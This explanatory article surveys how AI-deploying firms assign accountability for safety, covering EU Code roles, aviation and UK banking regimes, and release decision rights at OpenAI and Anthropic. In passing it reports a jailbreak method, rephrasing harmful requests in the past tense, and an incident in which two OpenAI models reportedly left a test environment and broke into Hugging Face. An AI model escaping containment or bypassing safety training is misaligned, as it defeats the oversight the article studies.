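# Organisational accountability for AI safety: governance structures, roles and incentives inside deploying firms

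## What accountability means inside a firm that deploys AI

Organisational accountability for AI safety is how a firm that deploys AI systems divides the work of keeping them safe and decides who answers for any harm they cause. It covers who chooses the tests, who can hold back a release, who checks those people's work, what the firm pays them for, and what happens when an employee warns of a problem. It applies both to AI companies that release their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to hospitals, banks and robotaxi operators that use AI in their daily business.

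Policy writers call this approach entity governance because it governs the organisation rather than any single model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) presents it as a foundation for other rules rather than a replacement for them, partly because it can become a compliance formality. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, reports that many organisations are still working out what accountability for AI looks like in their structures, policies and controls.

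### Accountability, responsibility and liability

A hypothetical bank has a chatbot in its app. A customer who is behind on a loan asks whether skipping two more payments would do any damage, and the chatbot answers that it would not. She skips them, the bank records a default, and she loses the mortgage offer she had been waiting for. Five parties contributed to this. A vendor trained the underlying language model and warned in its documentation against using it for financial advice. The bank's model team adapted the model and tested it thoroughly on card limits and opening hours, but hardly at all on debt. The product manager added loans to the chatbot's topics a week before launch. The risk officer noticed and wrote a reservation on a form that nobody had to answer. The board had approved an AI strategy but never asked how many customers the chatbot had misled.

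Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and a firm can share or delegate it, as this bank did. Accountability is the duty to answer for the outcome and face the consequences, and it stays with one person or body even when others do the work. Nobody at this bank is accountable for the chatbot. Each of the five can describe a task they completed or point to a colleague whose task came next. If the bank had made its head of retail banking accountable, that person would now owe the board an explanation and might lose a bonus or a job, even if someone else wrote the tests.

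Legal liability is separate from accountability inside the firm. A court or regulator decides it after the event, under rules the firm did not write. The bank may owe the customer compensation even if no employee broke a rule, and the head of retail banking may lose her job over something for which no court would hold her liable. Individuals inside the firm can also be liable. Under the British regime for senior managers in financial firms, which CII's *Good Practice Guide* (2018) summarises, each senior manager has a written statement of what they manage, and the regulator can punish them for failing to act as well as for acting wrongly.

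According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey produced with the help of more than 100 experts, it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Victims can already sue under tort or contract law, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, especially when the firm's risk management records are not public. It may also be unclear whether the model's developer, the builder of the application, the deployer or the user is to blame. A firm can decide who is accountable internally before the courts resolve these questions.

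### Provider and deployer

In the example, the vendor is the provider, the firm that develops and supplies an AI system, and the bank is the deployer, the firm that uses it in its own work. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models. A firm's duties depend on its role. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a news report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives examples from the transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with a machine. A shop that uses AI cameras to read customers' expressions and aim advertisements at them is a deployer and must put up a notice.

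Real supply chains involve more roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes the provider of the underlying model from the firm that fine-tunes it (trains it further for a purpose), the firm that integrates it into a product, and the deployer. The bank's model team did some of the work between provider and deployer, so the bank is more than a passive customer. But Chambers' *Introduction* to the EU rules notes that a firm that only uses another company's model is not the provider of that model.

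Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao that nobody can draw a single clear line of responsibility for AI, and that the technology's supplier, the organisation using it and the government must share responsibility. That is probably right about the chain as a whole, but accountability inside each firm need not be blurred as well. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) is stricter about government, arguing that an agency cannot shift public responsibility onto its vendors and should therefore map every role explicitly, from developer to auditor. The bank is in much the same position towards its customer, who has never heard of the vendor.

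### Four decisions that reach the running system

An organisation chart helps the bank's customer only when it changes a decision about the chatbot. The most important decisions are what to test, whether to release it, what to monitor, and when to stop it.

The bank's team tested what it knew how to test, and nobody was responsible for asking what customers in trouble would type. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) gives makers of the most advanced models more formal guidance on testing. Signatories to this voluntary code run light evaluations at chosen points in a model's life, which they may define by elapsed time, computing power used in training or number of users with access. They carry out a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

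To make a release decision, a firm compares the results of such an assessment with a standard of acceptable risk. Under the Code the process has four steps: identify the risks, analyse each one, determine whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, add safeguards and assess again. The third step requires someone to make a judgement. The bank had no standard and no rule about who applied it, so the launch went ahead on the scheduled date by default. If the bank had set out decision rights, the written rule on who may approve, delay, stop or restart an activity, the risk officer would have known whether her reservation could hold up the launch.

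Testing never covers everything. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got round models' safety training simply by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Monitoring after release can catch what the tests missed, if someone reviews the information it collects. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are especially useful. Other customers of the bank may well have received the same bad answer and paid anyway, and the bank could have treated each of those conversations as a warning. Signatories to the Code treat near misses as possible grounds for revising the Model Report, the document in which they justify a model's risks to the EU's AI Office.

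The last decision depends on stop authority, the power to halt a release or a running system without first getting permission. Suppose a call-centre supervisor hears about the loan advice on a Friday night. If she can't switch off answers about loans herself, they continue until Monday. AI companies' published policies are vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies meant to set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

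### The division of responsibilities in the EU Code

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Its chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted it with only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta signed none of it. The bank in the example falls outside the chapter, but Commitment 8 of the Code is unusually explicit about how to divide risk work inside an AI company, and the same division fits other firms with little adjustment.

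Measure 8.1 lists four responsibilities. The Code also distinguishes a management body's executive function, setting strategy and running the company, from its supervisory function, overseeing the executives.

| Responsibility | The work | Holder under the Code | Likely holder in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the firm assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory body, or another suitable independent body | Risk committee of the board |
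| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as a head of research or of product | Head of retail banking |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and watching over risk management, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | Chief risk officer |
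| Assurance | Telling the supervisory body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Head of internal audit |

Ownership of a risk goes to the people who build and sell the product because they make the choices that create it, even though they also have the most to gain from a launch. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, came to a similar view after discussing risks such as operational failure with practitioners. Firms managed these risks better when the decision-makers closest to the source owned them and a separate team provided expert challenge. Problems persisted or came back when firms spread responsibility over several teams and nobody was accountable from end to end. This is practitioners' testimony, not measurement, but it describes the bank's trouble rather well.

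The executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development, so that at least one senior person isn't responsible for getting products launched. Smaller companies must also make an executive responsible for monitoring, but they don't have to separate the roles in the same way. The scheme closely resembles the three lines model from banking, in which one group runs an activity, another oversees its risks, and internal auditors check both.

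Most questions about accountability for AI fall under the four responsibilities. Ownership covers whether one named executive should answer for safety and who may stop a release. Support and monitoring covers the standing and resources of safety teams, and Measure 8.2 lists staff, money, access to information and computing power among those resources. Assurance concerns internal and external auditors, and oversight concerns boards, safety committees and trusts. Measure 8.3, on risk culture, adds pay and warnings from staff. Its examples of a healthy culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff report that they feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who take information to the authorities. The remaining questions are what position deployers are in when they buy their AI from others, and how to run all the parts together.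 Airlines run theirs together through a safety management system, a firm-wide set of policy, risk assessment, performance checks and training.

The Code contains little on accountability in the strict sense. Several executives may own risks at once, and Measure 8.1 attaches no consequence to an individual who fails. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it is the part most in need of clarification. Outside pressure falls on the company as a whole. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate those models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Later that month it sent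 its first formal requests, some about model safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Leadership and incentives

A firm can fill in the table and still have an arrangement that does not work. Bengio and colleagues treat risk governance, the part of risk management that allocates roles and connects risk decisions to the firm's strategy, as the core that helps the other parts function. They write that organisational culture, leadership structure and incentives all affect risk management, and that leaders' commitment and incentives often affect how a policy works in practice. They describe internal review panels, advisory committees, trusts and ethics boards as possible mechanisms, without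 ranking them. The research they survey would not support much stronger claims.

Bengio and colleagues are more definite about the pressure from outside. A company that delays a model for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on third parties rather than the company. Seen this way, the bank's product manager was not careless, because she was rewarded for meeting the launch date and not for addressing the risk. They also report other researchers' argument that voluntary self-governance has weaknesses that outside auditing, verification and common standards could help correct.

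They say it is largely unknown whether any of this reduces harm. They found limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, which they attribute to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. In February 2026, six months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, they judged it too early to assess the new laws in detail.

### Four kinds of evidence

Claims that an internal arrangement makes a firm safer are based on accident investigations, comparisons between firms, natural experiments, or AI companies' disclosures, which others score.

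Accident investigations give the most detail. An investigator at the bank would find the unanswered reservation within days and recommend requiring replies to such notes in future. But investigators look where something has failed. Other banks may have left many reservations unanswered without any customers being harmed, and without knowing how common this is, nobody can say how much the unanswered note contributed. A warning also stands out more once the harm is known. There are also few public investigations of AI incidents. Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office an account of each serious incident, including the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, but EU law protects the confidentiality of these reports. Stelling and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can learn from accidents as older industries did, since some of the possible harms are irreversible and the technology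 changes quickly.

Comparing firms avoids the problem of studying only failures, but it can mislead about cause. If hospitals with a strong safety committee have fewer AI errors, the committee may be the reason. It is just as possible that cautious managers set up committees and also buy less risky software and hire more staff to check it, in which case copying the committee would achieve little. Comparisons can also make committees look dangerous, because firms often create them after an accident.

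A natural experiment deals with this problem better. An outside event, usually a change in the law, alters the structure of some firms but not of similar ones, so a later difference in safety is more likely to come from the structure. Such events are rare because legislators tend to change the rules for a whole industry at once, often after a disaster that has already made firms more careful. The Code's easier terms for smaller companies would give a researcher almost no providers to compare just above and just below the size limit, because there are only 5 to 15 providers in total.

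Most of the evidence from AI companies is either their own disclosures or scorecards that outsiders compile from those disclosures. The companies choose when and how to disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

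Stelling and colleagues produced one of the most thorough scorecards, rating each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The gap between ordinary and best practice was widest in risk governance, where the median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the best written commitment any competitor had already made on each criterion would score 75%.

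The scores are a much weaker measure of conduct. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A commitment also earns points whatever its quality, so a company can score well with danger thresholds too high to catch anything. The scores depend heavily on the choice of criteria as well. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that counts more than written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Their score for Anthropic is for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026. They acknowledge that, without independent audits, an outsider cannot distinguish a company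 with strong practices and sparse documents from one with detailed promises and poor follow-through.

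## One named executive who answers for safety

At the bank whose chatbot gave bad advice about loans, the risk officer assumed that somebody would act on her note, and the product manager assumed that somebody would stop the launch if the note mattered. When several people share a duty, each can reasonably expect another to do it. Naming one executive removes that excuse. If the head of retail banking knows before launch that she will answer for the chatbot, she has a reason to ask what the testers left out and whether anyone objected.

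Naming an executive achieves little by itself. She needs a written scope, or she can argue later that loan advice was the technology department's responsibility. She needs control of the budget and staff so that she can pay for better tests rather than only ask for them. She needs access to the board for decisions that exceed her authority. And she has to face consequences if she neglects the job.

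Bank presidents in New England in the 1860s and 1870s seem to have taken fewer risks when more of their own wealth was at stake. A president whose bank failed could lose personal wealth on top of his shares. New state laws let married women keep their own property, which put part of a couple's wealth out of creditors' reach, but only if they married after the law passed. Presidents who married under the new laws ran riskier banks, which borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. A banker's wedding date has little to do with his caution, so the difference in personal exposure is the likely cause. These were small banks, though, and their presidents probably knew much of the lending at first hand, whereas an executive at a large AI company depends on what subordinates tell her.

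### Aviation's accountable executive

Civil aviation has the clearest version of the role. Annex 19, the safety management standard of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, requires airlines and other aviation organisations to identify an accountable executive. This one person, usually the chief executive, answers for the safety management system, whatever other job they hold.

Part 5 of the US federal aviation regulations requires the accountable executive to have the final say over the operations that the company's certificate permits, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety. An airline therefore can't give the role to a safety director who has no budget. European rules call the post "accountable manager" and require the holder to have the authority to ensure that the airline can finance its activities and carry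 them out lawfully.

The executive signs the safety policy, makes sure staff know it, regularly reviews how safely the company is operating and orders action where performance is poor. Other managers do the daily work of coordinating the search for hazards, monitoring whether safeguards are effective and reporting to the executive.

Airlines adopted the role together with hazard reporting, audits and training, so their accident record can't show how much naming one executive contributed. Much of the role's influence also comes from the certificate. An airline that loses its certificate has to stop flying, which gives the executive a strong argument against colleagues who would rather spend the money elsewhere. AI companies hold no comparable certificate. The test of authority transfers to them more easily, since any firm can check whether the person it has named controls the relevant budget.

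### The British regime for senior managers

Britain introduced its version after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime took effect for banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

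The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how the regime works. A firm identifies who holds each senior management function, such as chief executive, head of operations or chair of the risk committee. It then divides prescribed responsibilities, including outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers, among them. The firm also draws a map of how the managers' written statements of responsibilities fit together. At the hypothetical bank, the head of operations would be responsible for the chatbot's software and the head of retail banking for the loans. Drawing the map would at least raise the question of which of them was responsible for the advice about loans.

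The regulators then vet the candidate. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications, and the regulators approved 1,146. They interviewed about 5% of candidates. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, but firms withdrew 98 that year, and a firm can withdraw when it expects a refusal.

Once in post, a manager must take reasonable steps to control the business and keep it within the rules, and must delegate with care. Harm alone doesn't prove a breach. Yonge, Howse and Harding report in *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability* that the government planned to presume senior managers responsible unless they could show otherwise, but dropped the idea in October 2015. The regulator therefore has to prove that the manager fell short.

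A case at TSB, a British bank, shows how this applies to technology that another company supplies. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 over a troubled move to a new computer system in 2018. He was responsible for TSB's compliance with the rules on outsourcing, but had not taken reasonable steps to ensure the bank managed and supervised its supplier properly. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million. A manager who buys in an AI model is in a similar position, because the manager must still check the supplier's work.

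### Evidence from surveys and interviews

To evaluate the regime, the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, and 120 replied. It also questioned its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and examined regulatory data. Of the senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry, and 83% saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of close colleagues. About 70% of supervisors had found that it helped them hold individuals to account. Firms also gave examples of improvements, such as more careful handovers when a senior manager leaves.

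These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Regulated firms were answering their own regulator, as the PRA acknowledges. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of some 1,500 institutions. The survey also measured opinions about behaviour, and it had no comparison group or count of failures before and after.

The PRA cites a separate annual survey of bank employees, who have less reason to praise the regime. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey covered a wider group of employees over time, which may explain some of this modest rise. The trade association UK Finance asked 60 senior managers at 25 banking institutions and found more caution at the top but less evidence of change among other staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks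 are now less likely to take risks*.

Academic research has produced similar findings, but with more complaints. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior people in the industry. Several said decisions were more conscientious and there were better records of how managers reached them. Others said managers called in lawyers or avoided risk to protect themselves. Interviewees did not support the claim that candidates were demanding "danger money" to take senior posts.

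Australia introduced a similar regime for large banks in 2018 and for smaller ones a year later. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations and found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. This is probably the best support for the mechanism, because the study examined both the executives' sense of accountability and their behaviour. But it relied on reports from executives and their subordinates, and nobody has shown that either country's regime reduced the number of serious failures.

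### How often regulators punish anyone

Regulators have rarely punished executives under the regime. From March 2016 to September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals over roughly the same period, and most of its completed cases concerned conduct from before the regime began. The law firm Linklaters, in *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA*, put the share of senior management posts under FCA investigation at about 0.02%.

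Recent figures are harder to interpret. FIN's *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that the FCA opened 23 enforcement operations between June and December 2025, six of them concerning only individuals. AML Intelligence puts such cases at fewer than 1% of new matters in 2025/26. Both figures can be right only if they count different things.

Hickman (2023) feared that regulators were wasting a potentially effective regime, but accepted that there might be few enforcement cases because the regime was preventing bad conduct. The enforcement figures fit both explanations, and the people she and Brener interviewed disagreed about which was right. Their article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), concludes that the lack of enforcement seems to matter little except for the signal it sends.

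That is plausible for managers who care about their reputation and must satisfy a regulator before taking their next job. It is less reassuring for AI companies. Long before any fine, a bank's supervisors ask which named manager is responsible for fixing a problem. Without supervisors or fines, a named executive at an AI company would answer only to the board.

### Reform and the guidance on AI

The UK government credits the regime with raising standards but is now trying to reduce its administrative cost. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), smaller rule changes took effect in April and July 2026, and a bill introduced in May would go further. For some senior posts, firms would notify the regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. The bill would also remove the requirement for statements of responsibilities from statute and let the regulators set their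 own rules on them. The duty to take reasonable steps would remain, but the regulators' check on some appointments would be weaker. The bill was still before the House of Lords in July.

AI can make that duty harder to meet. Simmons & Simmons report that no response to the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, argued for a different model of accountability. But the review found that when an AI system acts by itself within set limits and people only monitor it, a manager may be clearly accountable yet struggle to exercise real control or to prove that she did. It called for more guidance on what counts as reasonable steps in such cases.

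The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice but adds no rules. Firms must be able to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). By then 86% of firms were using AI, according to an FCA and Bank of England survey cited in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them. Staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, and arrangements added afterwards left gaps in accountability.

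In November the FCA reminded firms that their duties stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It is still unclear how much firms and managers must do to meet those duties. The lawyer David Rundle complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October examples shed little light on what the regulator expects. His complaint is fair, because a manager can't inspect every decision an autonomous system makes, and until a case is decided she has to guess how much testing and monitoring would protect her.

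### Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's companies

Among AI companies, Anthropic has come closest to naming one person. It has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since it first published its frontier safety framework in 2023. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and gives the officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on risk assessments
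- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company has broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret the policy where it is unclear

The officer's authority is less clear than the scope of the role. The officer oversees how resources are allocated, whereas an airline's accountable executive must control them. The officer also shares the main decision with the chief executive. Together they judge whether a Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models, is adequate, and decide what follows for development and deployment. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The policy sets no penalty for failure and no reporting line for the officer.

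It also does not name the holder. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. A founder is hard to ignore, which partly solves the problem of authority. But a chief science officer also has a stake in the models whose risks he must judge. Under the EU Code's division of work, such a person looks more like a risk owner than an independent monitor. A risk owner can reasonably be held accountable for safety, provided someone else does the monitoring.

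There is a little evidence of the arrangement in use. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed lapses from the policy's first year, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and changed its procedures. It deserves some credit for publishing them, but in the account it describes its compliance as a company and does not hold any individual accountable for the lapses.

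OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns legal responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code. The Irish company's directors oversee the relevant risks for EU purposes. Regulators therefore know which company to contact or fine. This has much less effect inside the firm, because only individuals can fear losing their jobs or raise difficult questions in meetings. The framework mentions senior staff such as the head of preparedness and the chief compliance officer, but mainly as people who may propose changes to the document.

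### Chief AI officers

Many organisations now have a chief AI officer, but the job is often something other than answering for safety. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in March 2024 to appoint one, and kept the post when it replaced that guidance in April 2025. The officer promotes the use of AI and coordinates how the agency manages the risks. For high-impact uses, agencies must follow minimum practices such as testing before deployment, but the officer can waive a practice in writing after assessing the risk in that case.

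A written waiver signed by the chief AI officer is useful because an investigator can later ask why the officer signed it. The role's weakness is that the same person must both promote the technology and decide when to relax its safeguards. Some agencies also gave the title to an official who already had another full-time job, such as chief information officer. The head of the programme that uses the system may still control its budget and staff, in which case the programme head manages the risk and the chief AI officer only advises.

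In business, the chief AI officer is usually in charge of AI strategy and adoption. Evidence about the role tends to cover how widely firms use AI or what they earn from it, rather than safety. A bank that hires a chief AI officer without changing its managers' written responsibilities may make matters worse, because the head of retail banking can now assume that the new officer is looking after the chatbot.

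### Scapegoats, figureheads and defensive managers

A firm might name an executive just to have someone to blame. Abarca was not the only cause of TSB's failure, but the bank was also fined, much more heavily than he was, and the regulator had to identify what he personally had failed to do. The PRA also treats individual accountability as an addition to the board's collective responsibility. A firm without a regulator has to provide these protections itself, by writing down what it expects of the executive and having someone independent judge whether she did it. Otherwise the board can refuse her the budget she asks for, dismiss her when something goes wrong, and still not provide the money.

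Firms can also name a figurehead. When the British regime began, some bankers avoided senior posts or played down their own importance, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. To guard against figureheads, aviation rules require whoever holds the role to control money and staff. British rules attach accountability to functions that a firm must fill, so that a powerful executive can't easily pass it down to a deputy. Neither approach works perfectly. Some firms told the PRA that the head of operations post was hard to fill because its scope was so wide, and one person can hardly understand every system in a large bank in detail.

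The third objection, that personal exposure makes managers defensive, has the most evidence. Half of the firms in the PRA's survey reported that the regime had increased risk aversion in the industry. Some of that aversion is welcome when the alternative is releasing a poorly tested chatbot. Clear accountability can also speed up decisions. The Australian researchers, quoted in Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR*, found that it had an empowering effect, so that "decisions get made, problems get resolved".

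Hiding problems would be much worse than caution, and the British evidence on it is less reassuring. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, who filled some 7,850 posts. It called the number modest. Perhaps nearly all of them behaved well, but firms may also have been reluctant to report their own leaders. The duty to take reasonable steps gives managers some reason not to hide problems, because a manager who finds a fault, records it and acts on it has a better defence than one who never looked. It does not help when a manager has already found a fault and wants to hide it. Staff then need a way to report the problem without relying on her. At Anthropic, for example, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must also reach a member of the board.

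## Who can approve, delay or stop a release

The hypothetical bank had no written decision rights, so its risk officer could comment on the chatbot's launch but not delay it. A firm that writes down these rights has to specify who can advise, who can block and who can decide, since these roles look similar on an organisation chart. It also has to settle what happens when the people in these roles disagree or one of them doesn't answer in time.

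### How the choice of decider changes the decision

Suppose a firm's testers suspect a fault in a model that is ready for release. Waiting to fix the fault would cost the firm D. Releasing now would cause harm costing H with probability p, so the expected cost of the harm is pH. The firm should wait if pH is greater than D, which is the same as p being greater than D/H. If the delay costs $20 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the firm should wait whenever the chance of harm is above 2%.

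Now suppose the decision belongs to a manager who bears a share a of the cost of delay and a share b of the cost of harm. She waits only if p is greater than aD/(bH). Her bonus and reputation depend heavily on the launch date, so she might bear 50% of the cost of delay. The harm may come much later and fall mostly on other people, so she might bear 5% of its cost. Her threshold is then 20%, ten times the firm's.

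At a 10% chance of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, five times the cost of waiting. But the manager would bear $10 million of the cost of waiting and only $5 million of the expected harm, so she launches. A careful manager would make the same choice, even if better testing had shown that the chance was exactly 10%.

The manager's choice depends only on the ratio of the two shares, so one who bore 0.5% of the loss from delay and 0.05% of the loss from harm would choose the same way. The firm can change the shares through pay or give the decision to somebody whose two shares are closer to equal.

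The example favours delay because it assumes that waiting removes the whole risk. If another month of testing would only halve the chance of harm, both thresholds double, to 4% and 40%. The example also assumes that the firm would bear all the harm. If the firm expected to pay for only $200 million of the $1 billion, its own threshold would be 10%, and a chief executive acting entirely in its interest would launch at a 5% chance of harm. Giving the decision to someone else in the firm can't correct that.

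In practice nobody knows p, so one person estimates it from test results and another decides whether the estimate is good enough. These two people have much of the power over a release, even if a third signs the approval.

### From test results to launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns these jobs in some detail. It covers three kinds of capability: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It aims to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

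Before release, staff run automated tests on each covered model and compare the scores with preset levels. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside evaluation.

The two capability thresholds are High, for models that significantly increase an existing risk, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of threat. High-capability models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical-capability models need them during development. For a model over either threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, which protections would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk is left. The group can then recommend release, request more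 tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He also provides the resources for safety work. The advisory group can't veto or "filibuster" a decision, because the framework lets the leadership decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee above the chief executive can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

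This is clearer than most of the policies that Stelling and colleagues examined, and it gives one person both the authority and the budget, as aviation rules do. The ban on filibusters also makes sense, because an undecided committee shouldn't be able to block a launch by default. But it lets the leadership act before the group has finished. A chief executive competing with other AI companies has strong reasons to launch, and the board can only reverse a bad decision if it hears of it in time.

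OpenAI makes it harder to overrule the group quietly by keeping a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive. For major releases, OpenAI has committed to publishing its own reasoning but not the group's advice, so outsiders can't tell how often the leadership has rejected that advice.

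In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its separate legal compliance framework, issued in May, still referred readers to the 2025 procedure for details of who decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes additional checks. A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The post is vaguer about who controls these checks, stating only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and that the board committee may oversee them.

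### From risk report to launch at Anthropic

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer base their decisions on Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. Anthropic can also issue an update on an individual model between reports. Covering the models together gives a fuller view of the company's total risk than a separate file for each launch would, but it ties the evidence less closely to any one release date.

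Employees often use a model long before customers do, so a check at public release can come too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the review before internal deployment.

Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, rather than just receive the executives' decision, if the decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose it. It is sensible not to leave that argument to the people running the launch, since they can nearly always find a less careful competitor. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival, but the conditions don't include board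 approval.

Outside review has become easier to trigger at Anthropic. Williams and Freund report that the February 2026 version of the company's policy required an independent reviewer only for an extremely capable model whose report the company had significantly redacted. Anthropic says that since April the trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and that it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

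The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as letting the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust each veto big advances in capability. This reading is fair where all four must agree. He adds that the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, so everything depends on trusting the company. Williams and Freund would have liked a rule requiring the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. Such a rule would add little burden and would fill a gap, because the board's approval depends on which argument the executives use rather than on how dangerous the model is.

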